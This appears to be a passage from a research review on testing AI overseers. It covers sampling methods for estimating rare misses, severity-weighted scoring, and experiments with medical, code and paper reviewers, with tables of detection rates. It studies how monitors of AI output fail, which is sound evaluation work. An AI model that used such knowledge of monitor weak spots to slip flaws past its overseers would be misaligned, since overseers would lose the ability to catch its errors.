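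Two studies from 2026 describe ways to find or measure rare failures of AI models with fewer trials. Both tested how often models give harmful answers, not how often overseers miss flaws, but parts of their methods could be adapted.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) note in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* that a model can answer the same prompt safely several times and then fail. If it fails 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that five answers will all be safe. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. Collecting 150 answers per prompt instead of five left the share of unsafe answers at 7.5%, but raised the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer from 771 to 1,554.

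To find such prompts more efficiently, they trained a program on the first five answers to predict which prompts were most likely to cause a failure. They then used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failure so far. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that later caused a failure, compared with an expected 10% for random selection. For another model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 18.7%. A simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to ones that had already caused a failure, provided much of the benefit.

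An experimenter could use the same approach to search for an AI overseer's weak spots. They would first have the overseer check every flawed output a few times, then focus later checks on flaws similar to those it had missed. This would find misses efficiently, but the measured miss rate would be too high because the sample favours difficult cases.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a method called importance sampling to estimate the rate itself. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then collect answers from this altered version. They give each harmful answer a weight to correct for the change:

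weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The estimated rate of harmful answers in the original model is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the number of answers collected. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 10% in the altered one, which gives it a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model would be harmful, and 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 gives 0.01%. In contrast, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. The researchers report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

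For an AI overseer, the rare event would be a report that fails to mention a known critical flaw. Experimenters would need to

- make a careless version of the overseer that misses such flaws more often, but can still produce every kind of faulty report that the original might write;
- calculate how likely both versions are to write each report, which usually requires access to the model's internals; and
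- decide reliably whether each report mentions the flaw.

The last requirement matters because an automatic judge's mistakes distort the measured miss rate. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automatic judge with a person's labels for 200 answers. The two agreed on 80%, and the judge recognised 76% of the answers the person called failures. If a judge overlooks 24% of an overseer's misses, a measured miss rate of 1% is really about 1.3%. Falsely reporting misses does more damage when misses are rare. A judge that wrongly reports a miss in one review out of 1,000 would completely hide a true miss rate of one in 10,000.

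Importance sampling is also narrower than the 299-defect test, because it estimates only how often an overseer would miss one particular flaw if it reviewed the same output many times. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. An overseer's miss rate might likewise change with the wording of the program's comments, so experimenters would still need many different flaws and outputs.

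The method doesn't work for human overseers, because nobody can calculate the probability that a person will write a given report. A person who has found a flaw once will also remember it. But experimenters can choose which outputs people check, as long as they record the chance of choosing each one.

For example, a cheap AI reviewer might sort 1,000 outputs with critical flaws into 100 that look hard and 900 that look easy. People then check all the hard outputs and a random sample of 100 easy ones. If they miss 30 flaws in the hard group and one in the easy sample, the raw miss rate is 31 out of 200, or 15.5%. But each output in the easy sample represents nine, so the corrected estimate is (30 + 9) ÷ 1,000 = 3.9%. One more miss in the easy sample would raise the estimate to 4.8%, so that sample must be large enough to show whether the AI reviewer sorted the outputs well.

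## What severity-scored experiments have found

Severity weighting reverses the ranking in the running example because Overseer A is good at finding minor defects and bad at finding critical ones. If real overseers that find more defects also find more of the critical ones, a plain average will usually rank the same overseer first as a severity-weighted score would. Several experiments in medicine, programming and research have reported errors by severity, which allows a first check of whether real overseers follow this pattern.

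### Severe errors in medical advice

NOHARM, the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how often an AI system's advice could seriously harm a patient if a doctor followed it without further thought. It contains 100 cases and ten variants of each, with changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items. The main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering.

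The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The variants add less information than the same number of independent cases would, because a system that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. With the correlations Wu and colleagues report (0.5 to 0.85), 1,100 items are about as informative as 116 to 183 independent cases.

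More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Harmful recommendations were rarer. In one published example, a patient with skin cancer had a severe reaction to a drug infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it more slowly, with other drugs beforehand.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It made severe errors in 37% of cases, all by omission, so no omission could count as severe in the other 63%. The worst system's rate was 24.6%, about two thirds of the rate for giving no advice. Some of the systems' recorded omissions may come from strict grading, because the AI grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it.

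The benchmark's main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines weighted precision and weighted recall. Recall is the weighted share of a case's appropriate actions that the answer includes. Precision is the weight of the answer's appropriate actions divided by the weight of all its actions that match the list of possible actions, including harmful ones. A partly right action, such as the correct drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

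Suppose the right plan has a vital blood test weighted 24 and two follow-up steps weighted 1 each. An answer gives both follow-up steps, omits the test and adds a harmful drug weighted 8. Its recall is 2 ÷ 26 = 7.7%, its precision is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, and its F1 is 11.1%. With equal weights, all three figures would be 66.7%.

A single answer can therefore score very differently with and without weights, but the study doesn't show whether weighting would change the ranking of the systems. To choose their weights, Wu and colleagues used a stability check that compares each set of weights with slightly different sets, not with equal weights.

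### Physicians with an AI assistant

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised crossover study, in which every participant works under every condition. In it, 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine wrote treatment plans for six cases each, producing 606 plans. Each physician could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, had a chat assistant running GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the remaining two.

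The plans had a higher severity-weighted F1 in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. The paper describes the gains as modest and plots the average for each condition without giving the figures. The gap was larger between plans for which physicians actually used AI and the rest, but that comparison is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

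Physicians with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone, possibly because they made little use of that help. Chat records from 222 cases in which physicians used an AI assistant show that they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the assistant.

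This does not show that physicians should accept everything an assistant suggests. Recall was the weaker of the score's two components for nearly all the AI systems, so longer plans have an advantage, and the ratings ignore the cost of extra tests. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not have considered part of the task despite instructions to be thorough.

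The study grades treatment plans rather than verdicts on someone else's work, so it is not an oversight experiment. A physician who recognises a dangerous suggestion and rejects it gets the same score as one who never received it. Measuring oversight would require counting how many of the assistant's severe errors the physicians caught.

### AI models that revise AI-written plans

In another part of the study, an AI model revised its own plan, revised another model's plan, or combined several independent plans. These setups outperformed the best single model only when a strong model produced the final plan. With the same final model and number of steps, the score was 2.6 percentage points higher when the model revised another model's plan than when it revised its own.

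Wu and colleagues see this as a possible form of automatic safety review. It is closer to oversight than the physician study, but the score still rates the final plan. A strong final model could raise the score by writing a better plan of its own, without noticing the earlier one's flaws. This objection applies less to the benefit of using a second model, because the final model was the same in both cases.

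*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested starting a new session as a way to make a reviewer more independent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions: reviewing once in a session that contained the original conversation, reviewing twice in such a session, reviewing in a separate session with the original instructions, and reviewing in a fresh session with only the finished work.

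| Type of review | All errors found | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 40% | 29% | 18% |
| Original session, once | 28.3% | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| Original session, twice | 22.7% | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| Separate session with instructions | 21.8% | 30% | 23% | 16% |

A single review in the original session had the highest plain recall, but the fresh session found more critical errors. The published rates imply that roughly 30 of the 150 errors were critical. With weights of 1:5:25, the fresh session would lead by about four percentage points. Severity scoring is meant to reveal such reversals, but the fresh session's eight-point lead on critical errors amounts to only two or three errors per run, and Song did not test whether it could be due to chance.

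Excluding one run affected the results as much as severity did. Song ran each condition three times, but later excluded one run of the single review in the original session. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's own output. With the run included, the fresh session led by 11 points on critical errors and slightly on major ones. After the exclusion, the only significant result is that a fresh session has a higher F1 score than a second review in the original session.

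### Code reviewers and severe defects

A larger comparison uses CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues' code review benchmark of 174 defects from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 13 of the defects low severity, 105 medium and 56 high. The researchers tested four AI models, each in two ways. In a single pass, the model read the code change and listed the problems it saw. With self-reflection, it also went back over its review, mainly to look for defects it had missed.

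The results can also be used to test whether weighting changes the ranking. The last column below applies weights of 1:5:25 to the published detection rates for low, medium and high severity.

| Reviewer | All defects | High severity only | Weighted 1:5:25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 33.7% | 48.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 33.0% | 45.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 37.5% | 34.1% |
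| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 38.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-reflection | 21.6% | 23.8% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single pass | 14.0% | 19.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, self-reflection | 13.4% | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

Weighting defects by severity does not change the ranking of the eight reviewers. Counting only high-severity defects swaps one pair, the single-pass reviews by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and only because one of the three AI judges credited GPT-5-mini with one extra defect. If a medium defect counts as five low ones, a high-severity defect must count as more than about 130 low ones for GPT-5-mini to rank above GPT-5.2.

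With self-reflection, the two GPT-5 models found 45.8% and 48.8% of high-severity defects, but 27.0% and 26.0% of medium ones. This is the opposite of Overseer A's pattern. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. The type of defect may explain why the stronger models found severe ones easier. Nearly half of the high-severity defects affected reliability, a category that includes crashes, and none of the low-severity defects did.

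This is only partly reassuring, since the best reviewer still missed just over half of the high-severity defects. The breakdown also changes which model gained more from self-reflection. Across all defects, Gemma gained 7.7 percentage points and GPT-5.2 gained 4.0, but on high-severity defects GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points and Gemma 4.8. These gains amount to between two and five defects, so they are only a reason to run a larger test.

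Changing what the score counted altered the reviewers' ranking far more than severity weights did. Gemini Code Assist, the commercial reviewer, ranked third out of nine for its share of useful comments but eighth for known defects found. GPT-5-mini with self-reflection found about as many defects as GPT-5.2, but its share of useful comments was 17 points lower.

Usefulness is also much harder to measure than detection. The three judges' detection rates for GPT-5-mini's single-pass reviews ranged from 21.3% to 25.9%, but their usefulness rates for the same comments ranged from 36.6% to 95.5%. When Pereira and colleagues gave one judge stricter instructions, its usefulness rate for GPT-5.2's single-pass comments fell from 81.7% to 38.2%, while the detection rate fell by half a percentage point.

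### Opposite findings on self-reflection

An earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), came to a different conclusion about self-reflection. Self-reflection raised GPT-5.2's detection rate from 27.0% to 32.8% but lowered its usefulness rate from 83.6% to 66.1%. For GPT-5-mini, detection rose from 18.4% to 27.6% and usefulness fell from 74.3% to 47.7%, which meant that more than half of its comments were noise. The researchers concluded that developers had to choose between finding more defects and keeping reviews readable.

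In CR-Bench-v2, self-reflection raised both rates for every model. The choice of judge cannot explain the reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge in March, was one of the three judges in the later version, and by its ratings there, usefulness rose from 81.7% to 89.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 74.8% to 78.5% for GPT-5-mini. The single-pass figures are close to those from March, so the difference lies mainly in the self-reflecting reviews or in how the judge rated them. CR-Bench-v2 does not discuss the change.

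The later result has broader support because it covers four models and three judges, up from two models and one judge. But neither version is a firm basis for deciding how heavily to penalize false alarms, because a judge's instructions can greatly affect measured usefulness. The finding that self-reflection catches more defects is more reliable because it appears in both versions and under all three judges, although GPT-5.2's gain in the later version was not statistically significant.

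In the March version, Pereira and colleagues wrote that all the reviewers found more high-severity defects than medium or low ones. In the later version, they limit this claim to the GPT-5 models and compare high-severity defects only with medium ones.

### Critical and minor flaws in research papers

Overseers of research papers differ more in the kinds of flaws they find. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. An AI judge extracted the criticisms from the reviews, discarded those it considered invalid and labelled the rest critical (such as faulty methods and proofs) or minor (such as misprints and formatting errors).

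| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| Human reviewers | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 ranks first on both critical and minor flaws, so it would stay first under any weighting. DeepReview ranks second on critical flaws and fourth on minor ones, while TreeReview ranks fourth on critical flaws and second on minor ones. If these averages applied to a single pool of flaws, the two would tie when critical flaws made up 45% of the total weight. If one flaw in ten in that pool were critical, TreeReview would have the higher unweighted recall, and DeepReview would overtake it once a critical flaw counted as more than about seven minor ones.

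The difference may come from what the systems look for. TreeReview devoted about 26% of its review to clarity and formatting, compared with 7% to 14% for the other AI systems, and a plain count of flaws would reward that focus.

Reviewer2's high scores are less certain than they look, because the list of reference flaws consists of what the reviewers themselves reported. A system that raises many objections adds many flaws to the list and then gets credit for finding them. Reviewer2 was not just guessing, since the judge found only about 3.6% of its criticisms false. But the study cannot measure how many critical flaws no reviewer reported.

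The severity labels are also doubtful. When 15 experienced researchers labelled flaws from 25 of the papers, their agreement with the AI judge had a kappa of only 0.33. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues add that all the labels were within one level of each other, but this is true of any labels on a two-level scale.

The researchers used severity in a second score, which measures whether a review puts its most important criticisms first. It gives a critical flaw a weight of 2 and a minor one 1, divides each weight by log₂(position in the review + 1), and compares the total with that of the best possible order. All the AI systems and the human reviewers scored between 0.967 and 0.984, which the researchers take as a sign that nearly every reviewer puts critical flaws first.

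The mild weights are another possible reason. A review that lists four minor flaws before its only critical one has the worst possible order but still scores 0.84. With a critical weight of 25, it would score 0.45.

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues also compared accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers' recall of critical flaws was 4.9 percentage points higher for rejected papers, and their recall of minor flaws was 1.8 points higher. None of the AI systems showed a significant difference for either kind of flaw. The researchers conclude that only people adjust their criticism to the quality of a paper. But the conferences base their decisions largely on the human reviews, so those reviews would match the decisions better than AI reviews even if they were no more accurate.

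### Planted errors from subtle to blatant

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used AI models to insert 357 errors into 30 real papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, so that they did not have to rely on the reviewers' own findings. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as contradictions, and each kind came in subtle, clear and blatant grades. Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers, and a panel of three AI judges decided which errors they had found.

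Almost every system found more errors as the grade rose, but the grades reflect how noticeable an error is, not how much harm it could do. A wrong sign in a less important term counts as subtle, and percentages that add up to more than 100 count as blatant. The wrong sign is harder to notice but could do more damage if somebody relied on the equation. The trend therefore confirms that blatant errors are easier to find, but it cannot show whether AI reviewers are better at catching harmful ones.

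The kind of error affected the ranking more clearly. In the astrophysics papers, a version of Claude Code with detailed instructions found 91.1% of the numerical errors, more than any other system, but only 26.7% of the citation errors. SKEPTHICAL, a reviewer the researchers built, looks up the cited papers. It found the most citation errors, 46.7%, and had the best total, 70.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with similar instructions at 61.3%. In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 scored 81.1% and SKEPTHICAL 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

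The mix of error types in an overseer test can therefore decide which reviewer scores best, even when every error has the same severity. The better reviewer may also differ between a setting where a wrong citation is minor and one where it is critical. Zubeldia and colleagues planted about 15 errors for each combination of type and grade in each field, too few to compare similar systems on blatant citation errors alone.

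### How often severity changed the order

Three of the experiments give enough figures to count how many pairs of reviewers change places when severity is taken into account.

| Experiment | Rankings compared | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|---:|
| Pereira and colleagues, CR-Bench-v2 | All defects and high-severity defects | 1 of 28 |
| Song | All errors and critical errors | 1 of 6 |
| Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues | Minor flaws and critical flaws | 4 of 15 |

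The last row is a stricter comparison than the others because it compares the two levels with each other rather than one level with the total. The low count for code reviewers matches two earlier results. The SHARP study of harmful answers found one change in 55 pairs when it switched from the mean to CVaR, and no weights that rise with severity could reverse DoorDash's main result.

Rankings most likely stayed stable because these experiments mostly compare strong AI models with weak ones, and a stronger model tends to find more defects of every severity. The changes occurred between reviewers of similar overall ability, or between reviewers that look for different things, such as TreeReview and DeepReview. A developer choosing between two versions of the same overseer faces a similar comparison, so a stable ranking of unrelated models is weak evidence of whether severity would affect the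 choice.

The tests are also too small to rule out further changes. With 56 high-severity defects, a detection rate of 45% has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring reviewers in the CR-Bench-v2 table.

Unreliable severity labels also make changes harder to see, because they mix the levels together. With the single rater from the section on labelling, half of the critical labels in the running example would be wrong. Overseer A's critical recall would appear to be about 54% instead of 20%, and Overseer B's about 87% instead of 90%. More than half of the gap between them would disappear, although the defects each overseer found would not have changed.
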